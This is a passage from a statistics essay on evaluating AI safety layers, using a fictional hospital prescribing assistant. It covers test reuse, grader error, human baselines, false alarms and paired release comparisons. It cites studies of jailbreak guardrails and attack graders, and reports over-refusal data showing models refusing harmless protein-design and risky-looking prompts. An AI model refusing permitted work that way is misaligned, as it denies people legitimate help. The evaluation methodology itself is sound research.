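Suppose the developers study the five failures, add rules to the rule checker that catch them, and run the same 120 requests again with no failures. This result of 0 of 120 doesn't justify reporting an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate, because the new rules were written to catch the failures found in those same requests.

The bound depends on how often a bad system would pass. Before the patch, the failure rate was about 4.2%. If the new rules cover only the three scenarios that failed, out of thousands possible on the wards, the true rate will hardly change. A system with that rate would have a 0.6% chance of no failures on 120 fresh and independent cases. On the old cases it is almost certain to have none, because the developers changed it until it passed. The patch may also have fixed a more general weakness, but we can't tell from the second run whether it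 did. Yang found that a rule layer missed more outside cases than cases its developers had used to patch it.

Evaluators can also overfit to a test by trying several configurations and reporting the best, even if they write no new rules. Arawjo describes a developer who has to choose among eight models and five prompts using 30 cases. If all 40 combinations had a true failure rate of 10% and failed independently, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would pass all 30 cases. The combinations share cases, so their failures would overlap and the real chance would probably be lower.

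The same thing can happen when the hospital adjusts the reviewer's threshold. If ten settings all had a true failure rate of 4.2%, and their failures were independent, the best-scoring one would still have two or fewer failures in 120 cases about 72% of the time, mostly by luck.

One remedy is to raise the bound to account for every configuration tried. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk of error by the number of configurations. With ten of them, the bound for a configuration with no failures in 120 independent cases rises from 2.5% to 4.3%. Arawjo considers Bonferroni too cautious when configurations are tested on the same cases, and offers software that widens the intervals by other methods and marks configurations that are statistically tied. Alternatively, evaluators can choose the best configuration on the old cases and test only that one on new cases.

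A third kind of reuse is to keep testing until the result looks good. Each extension after a failure gives a bad system another chance to pass. Suppose evaluators want to show that the failure rate is below 5%. They start with 59 cases and no failures allowed, then extend the test to 93 cases with one failure allowed, 124 with two, 153 with three and 181 with four, stopping as soon as the system passes. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 5% has about a 12% chance of passing at some point, and it would eventually pass if the evaluators could keep extending the test indefinitely.

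### Fresh cases, locked sets and plans

Rerunning the old requests can still show whether the patch broke something, but an estimate of the patched system's failure rate has to come from cases that played no part in the patch. These should be new scenarios, because a new wording of the warfarin request mostly tests the rule the developers just wrote. If nothing fails and we assume nothing about how wordings are related, a bound of 2.5% would take about 120 new scenarios, while another 30 scenarios in four wordings each would support only the 9.5% bound.

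The hospital could instead reserve part of its original test and never show those cases to the developers. It should split the test by scenario, because if two wordings of one scenario were separated, the developers would see a version of a reserved case. With a test this small, the reserved part would give only a loose bound. If the hospital reserved ten of its 30 scenarios and the system had no failures on them, the bound would be 7.2% if the wordings were independent and 25.9% if they always behaved alike. For a test of this size, I would use all 30 scenarios for development and write a new final set.

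A locked set stops being fresh and becomes another development set once developers use its results to make changes. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep locked sets under controlled access. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that takes a similar approach. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST tests models on data that the developers can't access.

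A written plan settles choices that a locked test set leaves open. Kaur asks evaluators to record four things before the release decision: the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to be able to detect, how they will choose cases and the decision criteria. The hospital should add the number of cases, the stopping rule, the configurations it will compare and how it will treat the four wordings. Evaluators can still investigate anything surprising, but they should label those findings as unplanned.

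The report should also list every run of the test, including abandoned ones, with the configuration and the number of failures. If the system failed five cases in the first run and none after developers patched it on those five, reporting only "no failures in 120 cases" is misleading. Readers also need the list to correct for selection, because the reported configuration could be the only one tested or the best of ten.

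### An example of careful wording

*ZeroGate* (Zexun Wang, 2026) describes a program that checks whether an AI agent's action still matches the one a reviewer approved. In tests, the program allowed none of the 1,360 actions it should have stopped, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 0.282%. The 1,360 actions came from 68 templates, each adapted to four domains (payments, email, software deployment and storage) and repeated five times with different identifiers. Wang calls the interval "descriptive" and writes that the cases are not "an independent sample of real-world attacks". Wang also discloses that the same people wrote the cases, the expected answers and the policy.

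The paper gives the structure of the test, so readers can work out how much the interval depends on it. If the five repeats add no information, there are effectively 272 cases and the upper limit is 1.4%. If the four domains add none either, there are effectively 68 cases and the limit is 5.3%. The paper also reports results for versions of the policy with one check removed, which wrongly allowed between 80 and 240 of the 1,360 actions. So the cases can detect at least some serious faults, though they can't provide a failure rate for real use.

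The hospital could describe its own result in the same way: "In the first run, before any fixes, none of 120 hazardous requests led to a severe failure. The requests were 30 scenarios in four wordings each. The 95% upper bound is 9.5% if each scenario counts as one case, and 2.5% if all 120 requests are independent. We chose the scenarios by hand, so neither bound necessarily applies to requests on the wards."

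## Mistakes in scoring the outputs

The hospital's result also depends on how accurate the grader is. If a language model graded the 120 hazardous cases and flagged five, it may have flagged a safe order by mistake or missed a dangerous one. With so few failures, one mistake changes the failure rate noticeably.

Sensitivity and specificity measure a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, so a grader with 80% sensitivity misses one failure in five. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, so a grader with 95% specificity wrongly flags one harmless case in 20.

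### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the true failure rate is *p*, some flags come from real failures and the rest from harmless cases:

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula fails if the denominator is zero. In that case the grader flags harmful and harmless cases equally often, so its flags carry no information. For five flags in 120 cases and a sensitivity of 0.8, the results are:

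| Specificity | False flags expected if all 120 cases were harmless | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 5.2% |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 4.0% |
| 0.95 | 6 | −1.1% |

The last result is impossible. A grader with 95% specificity would flag about six cases even if the assistant never failed, so it can't measure a rate this low. Analysts sometimes replace a negative result with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. Readers could easily mistake that zero for a finding of no failures, but it means the grader isn't accurate enough to measure the rate.

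Specificity matters so much here because nearly all the cases are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break the rules, a grader that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others will produce about as many false flags as true ones.

If the grader flags nothing, the bound on the true failure rate *p* depends on the grader's sensitivity. With 80% sensitivity and no false flags, each case has a 0.8*p* chance of being flagged. The 2.5% upper bound for 120 unflagged cases therefore applies to 0.8*p*, and dividing by 0.8 gives a bound of 3.1% on *p*. The more cautious bound, which counts each scenario as one case, rises from 9.5% to 11.9%.

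This only works if somebody has measured the sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. They conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from zero flags, which is right for a point estimate. Zero flags from a grader that catches most failures would still put an upper limit on the true rate, but this gate had caught none of the 23. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and did not use the output of the language model that was scoring the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed them all.

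### Uncertainty about the grader

Evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of cases that both humans and the grader have labelled. If the set is small, these estimates are uncertain too. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula adds a term for each:

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *r* is the observed rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless calibration cases. When failures are rare, *p*² is tiny and (1 − *p*)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about specificity usually dominates.

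Edwards and colleagues give an example from an HIV survey with numbers close to the hospital's. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. The correction lowers this rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. One more false positive among the 32 would have made the corrected rate negative.

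Suppose the hospital's grader was tested on drafts from an earlier version of the assistant and flagged 16 of 20 harmful drafts and 1 of 100 harmless ones. The corrected failure rate is 4.0%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The standard error was 1.8 points before the correction, and the corrected rate would have a standard error of 2.3 points if the grader's error rates were known exactly.

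A normal-approximation interval around the corrected rate performs poorly, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an interval that first adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, like the Agresti–Coull interval. For the hospital, this interval runs from 0% to 11.4%, whereas the Wilson interval, which assumes the grader makes no errors, runs from 1.8% to 9.4%. The lower limit reaches zero because one false flag in 100 is compatible with a false-flag rate of 5%, which would explain all five flags. To show that specificity is above 99%, the hospital would need 299 harmless drafts without a false flag.

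The same problem affected an early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the survey estimated an unweighted infection rate of 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. One reanalysis gave an interval of 0% to 2.1%. The test's specificity was probably between 98.8% and 99.8%, and at 98.8% false positives alone would account for a rate of 1.2%.

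### When a model grader saves human work

Lee and colleagues simulated tests of 1,000 cases with 200 calibration cases and an imperfect grader. For most true rates, intervals based on the grader's raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

They also asked whether evaluators would do better to use the human labels alone. A model can grade any number of cases cheaply, but correcting for its errors adds noise. If the grader is equally accurate on both kinds of case, their formula implies that to beat human labels it must be right about 85% of the time when the true rate is 50%, 96% when it is 5%, and 99% when it is 1%. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough.

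In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition for a pass-or-fail decision. Their method converts a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader. It keeps the risk of approving a bad system near a chosen level such as 5%, but it relies on normal approximations that they acknowledge may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

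Other methods, such as prediction-powered inference, get narrower intervals from the same labels. Prediction-powered inference starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled cases and adjusts it by the difference in flag rates between those cases and the full test. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test. They would be more common in the hospital's calibration set, where a sixth of the drafts are harmful, so the Rogan–Gladen formula suits that set better.

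The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test set as on the calibration set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored one grader's accuracy on two models' answers to biology questions as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The score was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models made the better one look worse, and the interval excluded the true value.

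In a layered system, the grader may be less sensitive to the harmful drafts that get through. Drafts that get past both of the hospital's layers are probably subtler than harmful drafts in general, and a language model grading them may miss them for the same reasons the reviewer did. If sensitivity were 80% on all harmful drafts but 50% on these, five correct flags would imply ten failures, a failure rate of 8.3%. The hospital should at least avoid using the same model as both reviewer and grader.

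### Measured error rates

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six graders on medical tasks. The study started with 193 correct records of AI agents working in a simulated patient-record system. It then made 416 copies with one planted error each, such as the wrong patient or a tenfold overdose. The last column below applies each grader's error rates to the hospital's five flags:

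| Grader | Planted errors flagged | Correct records flagged | Corrected rate for 5 flags in 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 4.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | negative |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | negative |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | negative |

The grader that catches the most errors is the least useful for measuring a low failure rate, though it would be good for finding drafts that a human should read. MedGemma, the only grader with medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses.

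A grader's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. When Ghafouri gave the graders only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and did not distinguish them from the faulty ones. Giving them the data the agent had retrieved helped a great deal. The hospital's grader should therefore be given the patient's record as well as the draft.

Graders can be far too strict. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a model grader with clinicians on 120 medical answers. The grader rated 44% of them unsafe, while a majority of clinicians rated only 6.7% unsafe. The grader flagged every answer the clinicians judged unsafe, but there were only eight, so the researchers collected 72 more answers from situations likely to produce unsafe ones. With one divergent rater excluded, the grader flagged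 all seven unsafe answers in this set, which is still compatible with a sensitivity as low as 65%.

Published error rates sometimes have the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its grader missed 9.6% of violations, but that is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. Its other figures imply about 195 harmful responses, so the miss rate was about 13%. The false-flag rate was also about 13%, not the reported 3.7%. *SARSteer* (2025) makes the same mistake with 3 misses in 500 responses. Only 186 were harmful, so the miss rate was 1.6%. More importantly, its grader flagged 43 of the 314 harmless responses (14%). In all 43, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. A hospital grader could similarly flag a reply that explains why ibuprofen and warfarin don't mix.

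The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four safety graders with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks. The graders' accuracy was often close to 50% on a balanced subset. However, humans labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged, which excluded obvious refusals that are easy to grade. The results therefore show that graders are poor at separating real successes from false ones among flagged responses, but they are weak evidence about accuracy on a whole test. The paper also found that false flags accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If an evaluation counts an attack as successful when any of several attempts succeeds, a human should therefore check each apparent success.

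### Reading the outputs

Evaluators with 10,000 outputs to score have to rely on a model grader and correct for its errors, but when there are only 120, people can read every flagged case and at least a sample of the rest. NAAIMES recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

Reviewers who read only the outputs marked as failures can't find the failures that the grader missed, so every correction they make lowers the failure rate. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist reviewed all 78 answers, out of 1,664, that an automated grader had marked wrong. The oncologist also reviewed 38 pairs in which two wordings of a question had produced one right and one wrong answer, but did not review most of the answers marked correct.

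Evaluators who sample the unflagged cases have to weight what they find. Suppose a pharmacist confirms that all five drafts the grader flagged are failures, then reads 23 of the 115 unflagged drafts and finds one more failure. The pharmacist read one in five of the unflagged drafts, so that failure represents about five. The best estimate is that the grader caught five of ten failures. Without weighting, it would appear to have caught five of six.

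If the pharmacist read 40 of the 115 and found no failures, there could still be up to six among the other 75, at 95% confidence. That would bring the total to 11 of 120, or 9.2%. For a test this small, it makes sense to read all 120.

The readers should not know the grader's verdict, what the layers decided or which configuration produced the output. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a human relabelled 185 responses without seeing the grader's labels. Mixing flagged and unflagged drafts in random order also helps, because a pharmacist who receives only "failures" will expect to find harm in them.

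Human readers also make mistakes, so at least two should label each draft independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *TAF-MED* (2026), two physicians agreed on 1,106 of 1,200 labels (92%), with a kappa of 0.86, and settled the rest together. Two annotators labelled 80 of the food-ordering conversations for Zhang and colleagues and agreed on 90%, but their kappa was only 0.61 because most conversations had no defect, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance. One annotator found 15 defects and the other found nine, with eight in common.

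Agreement between humans is also a fair standard for judging a model grader. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that on one set of cases physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time, and the best model agreed with them 82% of the time. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks.

For rare failures, evaluators should report how many cases each reader flagged and how many both flagged. If two pharmacists each flag five of the hospital's 120 drafts, and three of those drafts are the same, they agree on 97% of all the drafts but on only three of the seven that either one flagged. The failure rate could be from 2.5% to 5.8%, depending on how a third pharmacist rules on the other four.

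## Baselines and false alarms

Even with perfect grading, "5 failures in 120" doesn't tell the hospital whether the assistant is worth using. It also needs to know how the alternatives would do on the same cases. Each baseline tests a different unflattering explanation of a good result:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The model without its layers | The model would have avoided the harm anyway |
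| A system that blocks everything | The system avoids failures only by refusing to work |
| One cheap rule | A much simpler check would do as well |
| The previous release | The update changed nothing or made things worse |
| The present human practice | Staff already do better without the system |

### Simpler systems

In the hospital's test, 115 of the 120 hazardous requests ended without a harmful order. The layers stopped 31 of these, and the model avoided harm in the other 84 by itself. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured this split for one safety filter and found that the filter produced between 0% and 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on the test conditions. The split is easy to measure when a filter replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, since evaluators can count those messages separately. But the count doesn't show how much harm the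 filter prevented, because the model might have refused many of the same requests without it. To measure that, evaluators have to run the model alone.

A simple rule for the hospital might send every order for a dozen high-risk drugs to a pharmacist. Simple rules can do surprisingly well on familiar cases but poorly on new ones. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared simple classifiers based on word and character frequencies with language models trained to detect attacks. It used F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On attacks from familiar sources, the best simple classifier came within one point of the best language model at about a fifth of the cost. On attacks from new sources, every simple classifier scored below 0.43, and 72% of the attacks were confidently classified as harmless.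 A simple rule therefore needs testing on new cases, like any other system.

A detector needs testing on harmless inputs as well as malicious ones. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a detector of malicious instruction files for coding agents. Two scanners that look for suspicious patterns flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of 1,500 harmless files, while SkillGate flagged 1.13%.

### Human baselines

Doctors at the fictional hospital currently write the orders, and pharmacists check them. For a fair comparison, pharmacists would check the same 320 requests, written up as ordinary orders, with whatever alerts the hospital already uses.

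McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a report should say about a human baseline. Their standard covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but most of it applies here:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them;
- their results, with a measure of uncertainty;
- any differences between the test they took and the one the AI took;
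- how much time they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to do well.

*HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit.

Time limits matter because a pharmacist with ten minutes per order will catch more errors than one with 30 seconds. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly run human test sets the baseline too low, which makes a model look more dangerous in tests of dangerous knowledge. At the hospital, the same mistake would make the assistant look safer than current practice.

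A human baseline also needs enough people. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2025), who say that human baselines often use samples that are too small and that evaluators should ideally choose the sample size with a power calculation. NAAIMES likewise says that baselines should be statistically robust. If one pharmacist checked all 120 hazardous orders, the interval would describe that pharmacist and not the department.

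McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons for omitting a human baseline to be of two kinds. The comparison may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or uninformative because the task is trivial for people or earlier models already far exceed experts. A report without a human baseline should give the reason and offer another comparison, such as a stronger AI system or a threshold set by a panel of experts. Comparing AI systems only with each other is risky because each new one can look acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of danger keeps rising.

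### Why failures and false alarms belong side by side

A system that blocks everything has 0 failures in 120 hazardous requests and 200 false alarms in 200 ordinary ones. The hospital's full system has 5 failures and 22 false alarms (11.0%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 7.4% to 16.1%). In a table that showed only failures, the system that blocks everything would rank first, even though it is useless.

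When evaluators replay stored drafts, adding a layer that can only block drafts can't increase the number of failures or reduce the number of false alarms.

Training a model to refuse seems to involve a similar trade-off. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between how often models refused harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones that looked risky. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts.

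*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task with a harmless protein, a riskier one, and one from a tightly controlled organism or toxin. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, 94.6%, but it refused the harmless prompts almost as often (91.5%) as the most dangerous ones (95.3%). Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless prompts and 81.7% of the most dangerous ones.

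The researchers summarise this with Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A system that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Kimi scores 0.04 and Grok 0.79. The score depends heavily on which prompts count as dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.13 on the matched prompts but 0.92 when the researchers replaced the dangerous ones with 15 that were harmful beyond doubt.

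J cannot replace the two columns because it gives a percentage point of failures the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, and few hospitals would weight them equally. This equal weighting is why the hospital's full system scores 0.848 and the model with the reviewer alone scores 0.850.

Another way to compare systems is to fix the false-alarm rate and measure how much harmful content each one catches. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each model's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of safe items. Iris and a DeepSeek model have almost the same F1 on harmful requests (88.8% and 88.5%), but at this limit Iris catches 78.6% of them and DeepSeek 46.6%. Iris's developers made this comparison. They trained Iris to produce graded scores, and they chose the thresholds on the same items they report. The size of the gap may not carry over to other data, but the result shows that models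 with similar F1 can catch very different shares of harmful requests under the same false-alarm limit.

Evaluators can also measure the useful work that false alarms prevent. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without safety controls. It completed 59.2% with a filter that wrongly blocked 2.7% of safe tasks, and 45.2% with a filter that wrongly blocked 26.8%. Without the 61.9% baseline, readers might blame the filters for every task the agent failed to complete.

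### From the test to the wards

Unlike in the test, nearly every request on the wards is ordinary. If 1 request in 1,000 is hazardous, 100,000 requests include 100 hazardous ones and 99,900 ordinary ones. Multiplying by the observed rates gives:

| System | Failures per 100,000 requests | False alarms per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30 | 2,000 |
| Full system | 4 | 11,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 99,900 |

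The layers prevent about 26 failures and add about 9,000 false alarms, or roughly 350 for each failure prevented. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to clear each false alarm, clearing them all takes 300 hours. If hazardous requests were more common, at 1 in 50, the layers would add only about 17 false alarms per failure prevented.

These figures assume that the layers fail on the test's hazardous requests as often as on real ones, and that the 200 ordinary requests trigger the layers as often as real ones do. Both assumptions are doubtful. The 11% figure is too high if the evaluators chose ordinary requests that look dangerous, and too low if they chose only simple ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's internal activations, found that a low rate of false blocking on one set of harmless requests did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same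 topics as harmful ones. Ideally, the ordinary requests should be a random sample from the hospital's own records.

Chance adds more uncertainty, even if the test cases are perfectly representative. The full system could have from 2 to 9 failures and from 7,400 to 16,100 false alarms, based on the ends of the two Wilson intervals.

False alarms can also cause failures. Only about one in 350 of the blocked drafts a pharmacist reads would be harmful. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that clinicians already override many drug alerts, and that this can become a habit that makes them miss the ones that matter. If the hospital's pharmacists released half of the 26 harmful drafts that the layers caught, there would be 17 failures instead of 4. The test can't detect these extra failures because it counts every blocked draft as a success.

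Making alerts impossible to override can also be dangerous. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes an alert that was nearly impossible to override and led to clinically important delays in treatment.

### Comparing two releases on the same cases

Suppose the hospital's previous release failed on 11 of the same 120 hazardous requests. The new release fixes eight of those failures but introduces two others:

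| | New release fails | New release does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous release fails** | 3 | 8 |
| **Previous release does not fail** | 2 | 107 |

The failure rate fell from 9.2% to 4.2%. To find out whether chance could explain the drop, evaluators can use McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the ten requests on which the releases disagree, because the other 110 don't affect the difference between them. If the releases were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test asks how often ten tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2. With *b* fixes and *c* new failures, the formula in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) is:

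*p* = 2 × P(at most min(*b*, *c*) heads in *b* + *c* tosses), or 1 if that is smaller

For the hospital, the p-value is 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or 0.11, so the improvement is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A Newcombe interval, which extends Wilson's method to paired differences, runs from about half a percentage point more failures to 11 points fewer.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version of the test because they want to detect only deterioration. For the hospital, a one-sided test for improvement would give a p-value of 0.055. As with one-sided bounds, evaluators should choose the direction before they see the results.

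Kübler and colleagues also calculate that treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of cases can overstate the standard error of the difference. It is overstated by a factor of about 2.2 for two versions of a model that each get about half the questions right and disagree on 10%. Pairing helps the hospital less, reducing its standard error from 3.2 to 2.6 percentage points, because most failures in its test occur in only one release.

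The test assumes that the ten disagreements are independent, but they may not be, because each scenario appears in four wordings. The eight fixes could be two scenarios in all four wordings, and the two new failures could be one scenario in two wordings. Two scenarios would then have improved and one would have got worse, which is no evidence of improvement. Evaluators should therefore report how many scenarios changed as well as how many requests.

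Evaluators should also compare the two versions on ordinary requests, because an update can reduce failures simply by blocking more, or block more without reducing failures. Weidener and colleagues compared two releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 prompts, taking the majority result of five attempts at each. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them harmless, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 33% to 77%, while refusals of the most dangerous ones stayed at 100%. An exact test on the 23-to-0 split gives a *p*-value below one in a million.

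### The smallest difference a test can detect

With the exact test, even a perfect record of improvement needs at least six disagreements to reach significance, because five out of five gives *p* = 0.06. Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, report no unsafe responses in 500 attacks with their layered system and three in 500 for models without it. With only three disagreements, *p* can't be lower than 0.25. (The paper also claims a reduction of 34.1 percentage points on the same test, which these counts can't support.)

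Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Evaluators commonly aim for 80%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest difference that a paired comparison can detect with 80% power at the 5% level:

2.80 × √(*d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the share of cases on which the two systems disagree, and *n* is the number of cases. For the hospital, *d* is 10/120 and the result is 7.4 percentage points. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect the limits of their authority, uses the exact test instead. With 45 pairs and ten disagreements, that exact test can detect a difference of about 18.5 points. The same calculation for 120 pairs gives 6.9 points.

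The previous release failed on 9.2% of requests, so the hospital can reliably detect an improvement only if an update removes about three-quarters of those failures. If the releases continued to disagree on one request in 12, the hospital would need about 260 independent requests to detect a true difference of five percentage points, and about 1,600 to detect a difference of two.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing cases on which the two systems are unlikely to differ. They cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the cases whose results changed. The hospital could use a shortened test to check an update, but not to estimate a failure rate, because the remaining cases would be unusually difficult.

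### Many comparisons

Each comparison brings another chance of a false finding. If the hospital compares the new release with five equally good systems and the results are independent, there is up to a 23% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction would require *p* below 1% for each comparison.

Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. Evaluators sort the *p*-values, compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stop at the first that exceeds its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge* applies the method separately to each family of related tests. The largest family has 40 paired comparisons.

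Corrections for multiple comparisons make small differences harder to detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 language models as substitutes for survey respondents, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 respondents, a Holm–Bonferroni correction raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. In the hospital's exact test, a threshold of 1% raises the minimum number of disagreements needed for a significant result from six to eight, even if they all point the same way.

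With so few failures, it makes sense to name one main comparison in the plan, such as the new release against current practice, and test it at the full 5% significance level. Evaluators can report the other comparisons with intervals and label them exploratory.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "equally safe"

The hospital's *p*-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the two releases are equally safe, because with a small enough test, even the largest possible difference would not be statistically significant. The confidence interval includes zero difference, but it also includes a reduction of 11 percentage points, which is more than the previous release's observed failure rate.

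To claim that two systems are equivalent, evaluators have to state in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, called the margin, and then show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one at each end of the margin. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed version of a model performs as well as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh gives a formula for the number of cases needed if the two systems are in fact equally good:

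*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d*/*m*²

Here *m* is the margin. For the hospital, a margin of two percentage points would take about 1,290 requests. This gives 80% power to support the one-sided claim that the new system is not worse by more than the margin, although Singh describes it as the power to show equivalence. Equivalence requires both one-sided tests to succeed, and the chance of that is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the power to show equivalence to 80% and the number of requests to about 1,780. The hospital would probably be content with the one-sided claim, since it doesn't mind if the new release is safer.

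Many individual results can also change even when the overall failure rate does not. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems, averaging over five runs. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Across 1,707 comparisons from public data, the typical share of answers that changed was about five times the typical difference in scores.

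The two new failures deserve the hospital's attention even though the total fell, because pharmacists may have learned to watch for the previous release's mistakes but have no reason to expect these.

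## Measuring what each layer contributes

The hospital's two layers together stopped 31 of the model's 36 harmful drafts, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to each layer. The rule checker stops 24 drafts when it is the only layer, but only four more when the hospital adds it to a system that already has the reviewer. The gap comes from the 20 drafts that both layers catch:

| | Rule checker blocks | Rule checker misses |
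|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocks** | 20 | 7 |
| **Reviewer misses** | 4 | 5 |

The rule checker and the reviewer rarely flag the same ordinary request. Together they add 18 false alarms to the model's own four refusals: seven from the rule checker only, ten from the reviewer only and one from both.

### Measures and the questions they answer

In an ablation study, evaluators remove or add parts of a system to find out what those parts do. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two designs. Leave-one-out removes one component at a time from the full system, while add-one-in starts from the baseline and adds components one after another. Evaluators can also test each layer alone, or average its contribution over every possible order of adding the layers. Each pair of numbers in the table gives failures prevented, then false alarms added.

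| Measure | Rule checker | Reviewer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer alone | 24 / 8 | 27 / 11 | Which layer should we buy if we can have only one? |
| Added in sequence, rules first | 24 / 8 | 7 / 10 | What did each step of this rollout add? |
| Added in sequence, reviewer first | 4 / 7 | 27 / 11 | What would each step of the opposite rollout have added? |
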